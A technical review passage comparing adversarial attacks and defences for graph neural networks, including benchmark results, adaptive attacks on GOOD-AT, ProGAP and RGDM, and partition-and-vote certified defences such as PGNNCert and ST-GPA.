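*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared newer attacks and defences under equal conditions. They used six graphs, tuned every model on clean validation data and trained models more than 453,000 times. Their attacker may change one to five edges and targets one node at a time, so the benchmark doesn't include Metattack or any other attack on the whole test set. In each experiment they attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, including some with many edges and some with few.

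The table shows the share of target nodes that each model misclassified after poisoning with one edge per target, averaged over seven attacks. The figures for the undefended GCN are averages of the seven individual results.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 19.0% | Exceeded the time limit |
| GARNET | 20.5% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
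| GRAND | 20.8% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| GCORN | 22.7% | 20.0% | Exceeded the time limit |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.0% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| ElasticGNN | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.2% |
| NoisyGNN | 26.1% | 29.5% | 16.0% |
| Undefended GCN | 29.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| R-GCN | 30.2% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

Averaged over attacks, GNNGuard is far ahead, and R-GCN is no better than an undefended GCN on two of the three graphs. But this average is a poor measure of robustness, because a real attacker can choose the strongest attack.

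The average can be misleading, as GRAND's results show. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack that uses no gradients. For each change, the attacker randomly decides whether to add or remove an edge. The attacker either links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample, or samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose surroundings contain the most features. With two changes per target on Cora, this attack made GRAND misclassify 64.0% of the targets. With the same budget, the strongest attack on an undefended GCN reached 53.9%. GRAND averages over larger neighbourhoods than a two-layer GCN, which may explain why links to well-connected nodes do so much harm.

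Nettack was the best attack on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with and without defences, but it was among the worst on two graphs with little homophily. On those two graphs, the best attack overall was the Fast Gradient Attack, which changes the edges with the largest gradients in a trained model.

Nodes with few links were much easier to attack. Under three strong evasion attacks on Cora, the undefended models misclassified 88% of targets with one link and 6% of those with 14. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such difference when they let the attacker change links in proportion to the number a node had. Well-connected nodes can therefore still be attacked, but the attacker has to change more links for each one.

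GNNGuard's lead comes entirely from attacks that don't take the defence into account. In the 2022 study, it wasn't among the defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attack. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks tailored to a defence's core mechanism from their benchmark because they assume neither side knows the other's methods.

They made one limited exception by running PRBCD directly against ElasticGNN and R-GCN. For the poisoning test, they found edges that caused errors in the trained defence, then retrained it on the altered graph. The attack didn't differentiate through training, so it is a weaker form of adaptive poisoning than Meta-PGD.

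They describe the difference between the adaptive and transferred versions as marginal, but on Cora the adaptive version did less damage to R-GCN at every budget. With two changes per target, it made R-GCN misclassify 50.0% of the targets after poisoning, compared with 57.2% for the transferred edges, which were computed against a GCN. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the transferred edges, so this result shows a weakness in the adaptive attack and doesn't mean that knowledge of the defence is useless.

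## Defences attacked by their own authors

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked other people's defences. Some researchers now include adaptive attacks on their own defences in the papers that introduce them. Designers know their own defence best, but they have little reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it. GCN-SVD's designers, for instance, missed the attack that later broke it.

### Detectors trained on adversarial edges

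Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that most defences fail because each relies on one known property of false edges. They prefer to learn from examples how to tell false edges from genuine ones. They call false edges out-of-distribution, meaning that these edges come from a different source and should look different in some way, even if nobody can say how. The first author also led the study that introduced STRG.

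Their defence against evasion is called GOOD-AT. The defender starts with a clean graph and does the following:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Attack the graph with PGD, which draws its edges at random and so gives a different altered graph $A'$ each time.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's outputs for its two ends, together with their original features: $e_{uv} = [f(A',X)_u,\, f(A',X)_v,\, x_u,\, x_v]$.
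4. Train a small neural network, the detector, to tell the attack's edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are up to 20 detectors.
6. When a new graph arrives, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and classify the nodes with the fixed GCN.

This defence uses the same simulated attacks as adversarial training, but to train detectors instead of the classifier. Li, Chen and colleagues think adversarial training suits images better than graphs. If a paper in the graph has few links, an attack can replace most of its neighbours, and the model must then learn to give the old label to what is effectively a different paper. An added edge is also easier to undo than a change to an image, because the defender can delete it.

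Any single detector can delete an edge, but the wrong deletions evidently did little harm, since clean accuracy on Cora rose slightly, from 84.5% with five detectors to 85.3% with 20. Adding detectors could have removed many genuine edges. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine edges and their mistakes were unrelated, the defender would lose 18% of them.

### Getting past the detectors

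The adaptive attacker has the trained detectors and uses them in one of two ways. In the resampling attack, the attacker runs PGD as usual but, when drawing the final edges, throws out any that the detectors would flag and keeps drawing until the budget is spent. In the regularised attack, the attacker adds a penalty to PGD's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j} A'_{ij}\, d_k(e_{ij}),$$

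where $d_k(e_{ij})$ is the score that detector $k$ gives an edge and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. The table gives accuracy on Cora when the attacker changes the edges after training.

| Edges changed | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.26% | 84.25% | 82.59% | 82.94% |
| 9% | 72.15% | 82.71% | 79.38% | 80.54% |
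| 15% | 66.39% | 81.61% | 76.54% | 78.63% |

GOOD-AT has a clean accuracy of about 85%. At the highest rate, the resampling attack lowers this by roughly 8.5 points, compared with 3.5 for ordinary PGD. The same budget lowers the accuracy of an undefended GCN by almost 19 points. Adapting therefore makes the attack much more effective, but it still does less than half the damage possible without the defence.

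However, the size of that gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors scores 76.81% under ordinary PGD at a 15% rate, which is almost five points below the figure in the table and about the same as its score under the resampling attack. Li, Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Neither attack is as strong as it could be. The resampling attacker ignores the detectors while optimising and then keeps the changes they don't flag, when it could search only unflagged pairs from the start. The regularised attacker penalises the average detector score, but one high score is enough to delete an edge, so penalising the highest score would match the defence better. An attacker could also use more of the budget for deletions, because GOOD-AT only removes edges and cannot restore genuine ones, although each deletion usually does less harm than a false link.

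Gosch and colleagues warned that a model that has memorised the clean graph can appear robust in evasion tests. GOOD-AT's detectors train on every clean edge, so Li, Chen and colleagues also ran an inductive test. With 10% of the edges changed, GOOD-AT's accuracy was 76.0% on Cora and 69.2% on Citeseer, compared with 59.3% and 49.8% for a GCN. Memorisation can't explain that advantage, but the test used an ordinary PGD attack.

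### The trade-off between harm and detection

Li, Chen and colleagues conclude from these attacks that, in general, the more an attacker's edges differ from genuine ones, the more harm they do and the easier they are to detect, so an attacker who hides the edges does less damage. They call this a trade-off between effectiveness and defensibility.

The resampling attack is Li, Chen and colleagues' best evidence. The detectors delete none of its edges, so GOOD-AT becomes little more than an ordinary GCN, yet its accuracy is ten points higher than that of a GCN under unrestricted PGD. The undetected edges must therefore be less harmful in themselves. In contrast, many adaptive attacks on older defences also do great damage to other models. But Li, Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the undetected edges ineffective against a GCN, because a loss of eight or nine points is substantial.

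They present the trade-off as a conjecture about an "ideal" detector, which they define as one that leaves neither side able to do better by changing strategy. This definition already contains much of the conclusion, and it remains open how close a real detector comes to the ideal. Cora's homophily is 0.77, so many genuine citations cross topics, and a false link that resembles one of them would look normal while still mixing in words from the wrong class.

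Research on graph foundation models, which train on some graphs for use on others, has found a similar trade-off between evading detection and attacking successfully. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) reports that when an attacker tried to evade a detector on a model called GraphAny, the attack's success rate fell from 0.37 to 0.01. The detector still separated attacked from clean inputs with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another experiment, however, an attack on the distribution of features succeeded more often than the usual attack, at 0.66 compared with 0.46, and lowered the scores of two specialised detection tests to 0.60 and 0.54. Only a broader test still caught it. The trade-off therefore seems to depend heavily on what the defender measures.

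### What the 25,000 graphs tested

Li, Chen and colleagues say their experiments cover over 25,000 perturbed graphs. The core is a collection of about 2,700 graphs published by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which spans five splits, budgets up to 15%, and both poisoning and evasion. Li, Chen and colleagues don't explain how they reached the larger total. They may have counted each graph once for every model tested, since nine models would give 24,300.

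These graphs are only transfer attacks when used against newer defences. GOOD-AT did very well on the evasion graphs. On a scale where an MLP scores 0 and a model with perfect accuracy at every attack budget scores 1, it scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on Cora against each set of attacks. A GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61, and the real GCN scored 0.34 against the attack designed for it.

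GOOD-AT needs a clean graph to learn from, which a defender facing poisoning doesn't have, so Li, Chen and colleagues defended the poisoned graphs with a version of STRG's self-training. They added one step, cutting every link between the training nodes and the test nodes. This removes most of Metattack's changes, but also about 18% of Cora's genuine citations.

Self-training scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on Cora whichever model the attack targeted, three to five times the scores of most other defences. This consistency suggests that none of the attacks worked against it. Li, Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that poisoning tests need an attack designed for self-training.

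### A spread attack that never met the defence

They acknowledge that an attacker could get around self-training by adding edges only between test nodes or by spreading them over the whole graph. To measure how much spreading the edges weakens the attack, they modified Metattack to distribute them evenly. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, a GCN had 79.23% accuracy under the modified attack, compared with 76.36% under ordinary Metattack. At 20%, the figures were 66.84% and 60.31%.

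Measured from the clean accuracy of 83.56%, the spread attack still does 60% to 72% of the original damage, although Li, Chen and colleagues read the results as a severe loss for the attacker. At a 20% rate it lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, more than twice as much as BBGA, whose attacker knows less.

Part of the damage probably comes from edges that still touch training nodes. If the edges were spread evenly, about 19% of them, or 193 at this rate, would touch training nodes. Ordinary Metattack lowers accuracy by 7.2 points with 253 edges, so 193 might account for five or six. Zhan and Pei's version of Metattack, which had to avoid the training nodes, lowered accuracy by about nine points at the same rate. Together, these two effects would account for roughly 14 of the 17 points.

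The distinction matters because self-training ignores the original training nodes, so it should avoid most of the first part and incur most of the second. That would mean a loss of about nine points, but the published results can't confirm this because Li, Chen and colleagues tested the spread attack only on an undefended GCN and didn't aim edges at the pseudo-labelled papers. Their adaptive evidence therefore covers GOOD-AT under evasion but is of little use for judging self-training under poisoning.

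### Purification guided by prompts

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* introduces ProGAP, which uses a similar detector on poisoned graphs. ProGAP avoids needing a clean graph by training the detector on a different graph, such as PubMed when the defender wants to use it on Cora.

The detector scores each edge by combining the output of a GCN and small network like GOOD-AT's with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The defender deletes edges with low scores. Since a detector trained on one graph may be inaccurate on another, the defender also learns two "prompts", which are lists of numbers added to the features of certain nodes before they enter the detector.

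One prompt is for nodes whose neighbours mostly have few links, and the other is for nodes whose neighbours mostly have little in common with the nodes around them. Attackers often target both kinds of neighbour. A node counts as having few links if it has fewer than $\mu - H\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of links per node in the graph, and $H$ is the average feature similarity of linked nodes. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and $H$ at 0.2, the cut-off would be three links.

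The defender then trains a classifier on the purified graph, using the original labels and some confident pseudo-labels from an MLP. The classifier's loss also adjusts the prompts, while the detector stays fixed. Unlike STRG, ProGAP keeps the original training nodes. Removing the pseudo-labels lowers accuracy on Cora under a 25% Metattack only from 77.41% to 77.08%, whereas removing the GCN half of the detector lowers it to 62.83% and removing the similarity half lowers it to 65.71%. An attacker should therefore focus on fooling the detector more than on which nodes have pseudo-labels.

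In the paper, the adaptive attacker has full access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier. It tries to find edges that survive purification and then maximise the classifier's loss. The table shows accuracy under ordinary Metattack, with PubMed as the detector's training graph, and under adaptive poisoning.

| Graph | ProGAP, clean | ProGAP, Metattack 25% | ProGAP, Metattack 50% | ProGAP, adaptive | GCN, adaptive |
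|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.49% | 77.41% | 77.31% | 72.14% | 59.67% |
| Citeseer | 73.15% | 70.92% | 69.70% | 67.69% | 45.64% |
| Cora-ML | 82.01% | 78.62% | 77.26% | 75.60% | 64.77% |
| PubMed | 85.28% | 83.64% | 81.98% | 84.64% | 82.54% |

ProGAP outperforms the GCN by a wide margin on the first three graphs, but the paper gives no perturbation rate for the adaptive attacks, so readers can't tell how much difference adaptation made. On PubMed, ProGAP did better under the adaptive attack than under a 25% Metattack.

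It is also unclear whether the attack was adapted to ProGAP. The threat model describes such an attack, but the results section describes the attacks as "targeting classical defenses". If the edges came from attacks on older models, this is another transfer test. The GCN's accuracy under adaptive poisoning is within 0.7 points of its accuracy under adaptive evasion on every graph, which suggests that the same edges were used for both. GRAND scores 27.80% on Cora-ML in both tests, with almost no variation between runs, so it may have been assigning nearly every paper to the same class.

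An attack on ProGAP itself would have to deal with a yes-or-no deletion step and prompts that change when the graph does. The paper doesn't describe how its attacker handled either. Both look manageable, since the attacker could replace the deletion with a smooth weight during the search and retrain the prompts as edges accumulate. A full run of the defence takes about four seconds on Cora, so running it once for each of the 1,267 changes in a 25% attack would take less than an hour and a half, plus the time for gradients. Linking papers that share vocabulary but not a topic would be a natural place to start, as it was against GNNGuard.

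### Synthetic nodes from a diffusion model

The Robust Graph Diffusion Model leaves the attacker's edges in place and adds new, labelled nodes to outweigh them. As *RGDM* describes it, the defender works in four stages:

1. Train an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. This network compresses each node's features and links into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs them from it. It also learns a mask that leaves out suspicious edges.
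2. Train a diffusion model on the lists that belong to labelled nodes, so that it can turn random noise into a new list for any chosen class.
3. Decode the new lists into synthetic nodes, each with features, a class and links to real nodes.
4. Train a classifier on the original graph and the synthetic nodes together.

On Citeseer, the defender added 785 synthetic edges to a graph poisoned at a 25% rate, which lowered the attacker's share of edges to 20.6% without removing any false edges. The autoencoder also has a penalty that favours broad patterns in the compressed lists, because label information is more concentrated in those patterns than the attack's effects are.

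RGDM works with any classifier. Under a 25% Metattack on Cora, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%. It added much less to SG-GSR, an existing robust model, but RGDM with SG-GSR is the stronger combination and the one used in the adaptive tests. The attacker knows the whole defence and runs Metattack on the finished graph, just before the classifier trains. The attacker can change links to both synthetic and real nodes. In a second version, the attacker also differentiates through the edge mask. Because the mask is binary, the attacker uses a straight-through gradient, which rounds the mask when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

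| Graph | Metattack: SG-GSR | Metattack: with RGDM | Adaptive: SG-GSR | Adaptive: with RGDM | Through mask: SG-GSR | Through mask: with RGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% | 79.1% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.7% | 75.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Polblogs | 87.8% | 88.8% | 84.7% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| PubMed | 87.2% | 88.6% | 84.9% | 87.2% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

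The budget is fixed at 25% of the original graph's edges. Adaptation lowers RGDM's score by one to two points in the first version and by two to three in the second.

The first adaptive attack hurts SG-GSR more without RGDM than with it, although an attack tailored to RGDM should do the opposite. The paper doesn't explain which graph the plain SG-GSR trains on in these tests, and the plain SG-GSR's accuracy even changes when the attacker differentiates through a mask that this model lacks. The gap between the two columns is therefore hard to interpret, and the drop in RGDM's own accuracy is more useful.

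### Whether that tests the whole pipeline

A real poisoner acts before the defender does anything. In RGDM's adaptive test, the attacker waits until the defender has trained the autoencoder and the diffusion model and generated the synthetic nodes. The attacker can then edit a graph inside the defender's own system, which outsiders normally can't do. But the timing also shields these first three stages from the adaptive attack, because the attacker's edges never reach the generator's training data.

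A poisoner may be able to do the most harm in those stages. If false edges lead the autoencoder to associate two classes, the diffusion model could produce hundreds of synthetic nodes with misleading links. RGDM holds up well in the ordinary Metattack tests, which cover all four stages, but that attack isn't adapted to RGDM. The adaptive attack is adapted only to the end of the pipeline.

Differentiating through the whole defence would take a lot of computation. The autoencoder and the diffusion model each train for 3,000 rounds, while Metattack differentiates through 100 steps per edge. Training the autoencoder on PubMed takes 153 minutes on a powerful graphics card, so repeating it for each of the roughly 11,000 edges in a 25% attack would take over three years. According to the paper, its attacker does not differentiate through the diffusion model's sampling.

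A test without those gradients would take less compute. The attacker could prepare 20 poisoned versions of the original graph, run the complete defence on each, and keep the most damaging one. On PubMed, the autoencoder training would take about two days. This test might miss the most harmful edges, but it would let the attacker choose among graphs by their effect on the whole pipeline.

### How the tests compare

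| | GOOD-AT (evasion) | Self-training (poisoning) | ProGAP | RGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack run on the defence itself? | Yes | No, only on a GCN | Unclear | Yes, on the last stage |
| Gradient through every stage? | No, the deletion step is left out | No | Not described | No, the diffusion model is left out |
| Yes-or-no steps | Rejected edges or a penalty | Not attacked | Not described | Straight-through gradient for the mask |
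| Same budget as the ordinary attack? | Yes, 3% to 15% | Yes, 5% to 20% | Rate not given | Yes, 25% |
| Edges aimed at what the defence relies on? | At pairs the detectors miss | No, spread evenly | Not described | Can target synthetic nodes |

RGDM's attacker comes closest to redirecting its edges towards new training nodes. The synthetic nodes have labels and help train the classifier, so Metattack should target them for the same reason it targets ordinary training nodes. The paper doesn't report how many of the attack's edges connect to them.

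In a test on Cora with Pro-GNN as the classifier, RGDM worked best with five synthetic nodes for every labelled one. That would give the classifier about 1,490 training nodes, or 40% of the enlarged graph. Metattack is much weaker when nearly half of the nodes are in training, so some of RGDM's resistance could come simply from having more training nodes.

### The case for self-run tests

The designers' case is strongest for GOOD-AT. When an adaptive attack fails, a common objection is that harmful edges existed but a bad gradient kept the attack from finding them. The resampling attack is less open to this objection because it needs only the detectors' output for each edge, not their gradients. Its edges got past the defence but still did less harm.

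RGDM's designers make a narrower claim. They report gains on all four graphs over ten runs, at the original budget and with the synthetic nodes exposed to attack, but say this doesn't guarantee robustness to other adaptive attacks. For the first version of the attack, they report p-values between 0.003 and 0.012. These make it unlikely that chance explains RGDM's lead over SG-GSR, but they don't measure how a better attacker would do. ProGAP's paper claims robustness even when the attacker has complete information, but its description of the attacks doesn't support that claim.

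Independent tests of GOOD-AT would carry more weight, but later papers have so far mostly borrowed from it instead of testing it. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats its argument about out-of-distribution edges without retesting the defence. ProGAP's detector describes edges in almost the same way, but ProGAP's comparison of eight defences omits GOOD-AT, as does RGDM's main comparison.

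All three groups have published their code, so outsiders could run the missing tests. The easiest test would apply the spread Metattack to self-training, since both already exist and the experiment needs only Cora.

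## Guarantees that hold however the attacker adapts

Every test so far has covered only attacks that someone had already thought of. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change a given prediction, whether the attacker concentrates the edges, spreads them out or aims them at pseudo-labelled nodes. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on a model's robustness, while attacks give an upper bound. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably stay the same under any attack of a given size.

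### One change, one vote

Most certificates against poisoning go back to Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, who worked with images. Their defender does the following:

1. Assign each training image to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the image's data into a part number.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always gives the same classifier.
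3. Let the classifiers vote on each test image. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

The part number depends only on the image itself, so adding or removing one image never moves another. One such change therefore affects one part, one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the certified size is

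$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a defender divides Cora's edges into 60 parts, and a paper gets 41 votes for genetic algorithms, 12 for reinforcement learning and 7 for other topics. The lead is 29, so the certified size is 14. If an attacker spoils 14 votes, the result is at worst 27 to 26, and the prediction stands. Spoiling 15 could make it 26 to 27, which would change the prediction.

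The defender can use this guarantee without having a clean graph. If the vote on the received graph has a certified size of 14 and the attacker made at most 14 changes, the clean graph is within 14 changes of the received one and would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but the attacker's changes would not be the cause.

With $k$ parts, even a unanimous vote certifies at most $k/2$ changes. Certifying more changes therefore requires more parts, which leaves less data for each classifier. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The certified size is the attack size at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

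| Parts | Accuracy, all data divided | Certified size | Accuracy, only labels divided | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | None | 89.02% | 392 |

In the version on the right, the attacker can change only labels. The images are trustworthy, so all the classifiers can share features learned from the whole collection, and the defender divides only the labels. Certificates for graphs also depend on what the attacker can change, because the defender has to divide that data and can share everything else across the classifiers.

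### PGNNCert

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the vote to graphs in a defence called PGNNCert. The guarantee covers added and deleted edges, added and deleted nodes, altered features and any mixture of these, but not altered labels. PGNNCert works for node classification and for graph classification, where the model predicts one label for a whole graph, such as a protein.

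The defender can divide the graph in two ways. In the edge-centric version, the defender assigns each edge to one part by hashing the ID numbers of the two nodes it joins. In the node-centric version, the defender treats each edge as two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges into the same part. The table gives the maximum number of votes that one change can affect in node classification.

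| Change | Edge-centric | Node-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge | 1 | 2 |
| Add or delete a node with $m$ edges | $m$ | 1 |
| Alter the features of a node with $m$ edges | $m$ | 1 |

The last row is doubtful. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, object that the guarantee for features holds only in graph classification, because in node classification every node is in every part. If an attacker rewrites a training paper, all the classifiers train on the altered words.

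The defence usually reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly. With 30% of the nodes used for training, a GCN's accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, and didn't fall at all on Citeseer. The largest loss was on AIDS, a set of molecular graphs, where the edge-centric version scored 88% compared with 99% for an ordinary GCN. The defender also has to train one classifier for each part.

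On Cora-ML with 60 parts, the node-centric version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% at size 25. Each prediction counted in that figure must have had a lead of at least 50 votes out of 60. Since an edge between existing nodes counts twice, size 25 covers only 12 such edges, although Li, Pang and colleagues describe it as 25 edges and nodes.

For graph classification, they compared PGNNCert with bagging, an older certification method that trains each classifier on a random sample of the training graphs. The table gives certified accuracy on two sets of protein graphs.

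| Graphs | Method | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | Edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD | Node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Proteins | Edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Proteins | Node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Proteins | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |

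The node classification results are less impressive than they look. This version of Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, so each of the 60 parts gets about 140 edges, and at least nine in ten nodes have no edges in a given part. The classifiers agree so often largely because they hardly use the edges. An MLP ignores edges entirely, so false ones cannot affect it. Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on their own data splits and found that its certified accuracy was lower than an MLP's accuracy on every graph they tried. A defender facing edge changes in node classification would therefore do better to ignore the edges. The comparison did not cover graph classification.

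### Filling the parts with pseudo-labels

The ST-GPA certificate covers changed labels, changed edges or both. To compensate for the shortage of data in each part, the defender runs self-training separately within it.

Cora-ML has only 843 training labels in their split, so each of 80 parts gets about ten labels to cover seven classes. An ensemble of GCNs trained directly on these parts reached only about 40% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the data. With more than about 100 parts, some have no labels.

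Against label changes, the defender gives every part the whole graph and all the features, and divides only the labels, by hashing the features of the labelled nodes. Each part then goes through these steps:

1. Spread the part's labels along the links with label propagation, which needs no trained model.
2. Take the 50 nodes with the highest scores for each class as pseudo-labelled nodes.
3. Train a GCN on the true labels and pseudo-labels together, and add its 50 most confident predictions per class.
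4. Train the final GCN, which casts the part's vote.

Label propagation repeatedly updates a table $S$ that has a row for each node and a column for each class:

$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \bar{A} S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y.$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the adjacency matrix scaled by the nodes' link counts, and $Y$ holds the part's true labels. With $\alpha = 0.9$, most of a node's new score comes from its neighbours, and the second term adds the true labels back at each step.

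A false label can corrupt hundreds of pseudo-labels this way, but the defender never passes pseudo-labels from one part to another, so the damage stays in one part and changes only one vote. If the parts pooled their pseudo-labels, one false label could reach every classifier and the proof would fail. The parts do share the links and features, so this version gives no guarantee if the attacker changes those as well.

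To defend against edge changes, the defender gives every part all the labels and divides the edges among the parts by hashing the features of the two nodes each edge connects. With 800 parts, each gets about ten of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges. The defender trains a GCN on each part, adds synthetic edges between nodes that this GCN confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second GCN on the result. The synthetic edges usually outnumber those in the original graph, in some experiments by 20 to one. The version that defends against both kinds of change divides the labels as well as the edges and repeats all these steps in each part.

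### What each step adds

Both kinds of self-training raise certified accuracy, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues show the gains from each step only as curves. Label propagation followed by the GCN's own pseudo-labels generally worked best, probably because a GCN can't learn much from ten labels and label propagation gives it several hundred to start from. Further rounds helped only slightly.

Together, the steps raised the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered data to about 80% for the label certificate, 76% for the edge certificate and 67% for the joint one. Certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures. More accurate classifiers also agree more often, which widens the lead in votes and increases the certified size.

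They also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert, a certificate by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) that needs no partition. LabelCert computes exactly how many false labels would change a prediction, but only for infinitely wide networks and small numbers of labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 5% of the labels changed, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert. With 10% changed, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for LabelCert. The comparison at 5% is imprecise because ST-GPA's result had a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

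The joint certificate is much weaker on small graphs. Dividing both labels and edges leaves so little data in each part that the defender can use only about ten parts and can certify hardly any predictions against even one change. All versions also depend on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, they began to help when 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well when more than 70% did.

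Unlike PGNNCert, ST-GPA's edge certificate beats an MLP, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. With ten genuine edges among 2,810 nodes, the first GCN in each part is almost an MLP, and nearly all the edges the second one uses are synthetic. A defender could build the synthetic edges from an MLP's predictions, with no genuine edges, and the resulting model would withstand any number of edge changes. The study's baseline is a plain MLP without self-training, so it's unclear how much of ST-GPA's advantage comes from the graph's genuine edges.

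### Spreading over parts, concentrating on nodes

Because of the vote, an attacker does better to spread false edges over many parts than to concentrate them in one. A hundred false edges in one part can change only one vote, while fifteen in different parts could overturn the prediction in the example. The attacker can still attach all the edges to the same few nodes, because the parts are not regions of the graph.

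ST-GPA assigns each edge to a part using the features of both its end nodes. An attacker who attaches false edges to one training paper in Cora-ML can choose from 2,809 partners, or about 3.5 for each of the 800 parts. If the attacker knows the hash function, they can therefore place a false edge from that paper in almost any part. The edge-centric version of PGNNCert gives the attacker about 50 partners per part.

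The same trick works against a single test paper. In a part where the paper has no genuine links, one false neighbour makes up half of the average that a GCN computes for the paper in each round. This could plausibly flip that part's vote in PGNNCert, but is less likely to in ST-GPA, where synthetic edges would dilute the false one. An attacker who wants to fool the model about one paper should therefore attach the false edges to that paper and spread them over the parts.

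In the node-centric version of PGNNCert, all of a training paper's outgoing links are in one part, so $m$ false edges attached to it affect at most $m+1$ parts. The attacker can reach the full two votes per edge only by choosing edges that share no nodes, as in a spread attack. Adding new papers takes much less effort. Each one counts as a single vote however many links it has, so the attacker could create one for each part and link it to every training paper.

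For label changes, the only location that matters is the part to which the hash assigns each label. The attacker would change one label in each of many parts, and the labelled papers could be anywhere in the graph.

These choices affect how much damage an attack does, but not whether the certificates hold. A defender can use a certificate without knowing whether the attacker is familiar with it.

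### Certified sizes and attack budgets

In most experiments, attackers can change 5% to 20% of the edges. The table shows the largest sizes each certificate could reach, even if every vote were unanimous.

| Certificate | Parts | Largest possible size | Share of edges or training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert, edge-centric, Cora-ML | 60 | 30 edges | 0.4% |
| ST-GPA, edges, Cora-ML | 800 | 400 edges | 5.0% |
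| ST-GPA, edges, PubMed | 800 | 400 edges | 0.9% |
| ST-GPA, labels, Cora-ML | 80 | 40 labels | 4.7% |
| ST-GPA, labels, PubMed | 500 | 250 labels | 4.2% |

Only the second row reaches the bottom of the usual range. Real votes are rarely unanimous, so the certified sizes for most nodes are smaller.

A larger graph doesn't solve the problem. To certify a share $\delta$ of $|E|$ edges, the defender needs at least $2\delta|E|$ parts, which leaves at most

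$$\frac{|E|}{2\delta|E|} = \frac{1}{2\delta}$$

edges in each on average. That is ten edges at a 5% rate and two or three at 20%, however large the graph. The same limit applies to labels. On OGBN-ArXiv, certifying 5% of the labels would leave ten labels per part for 40 classes.

*Finite Aggregation*, a variant introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), reuses data by training several classifiers on each item. This can help a little, although one change can then affect several votes. But there may not be much room for improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that the classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

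### When a certificate fails

If a prediction has a certified size of 14, an attack with 15 changes may or may not exist. The proof assumes that one change is enough to move a vote to the runner-up, which is often too pessimistic.

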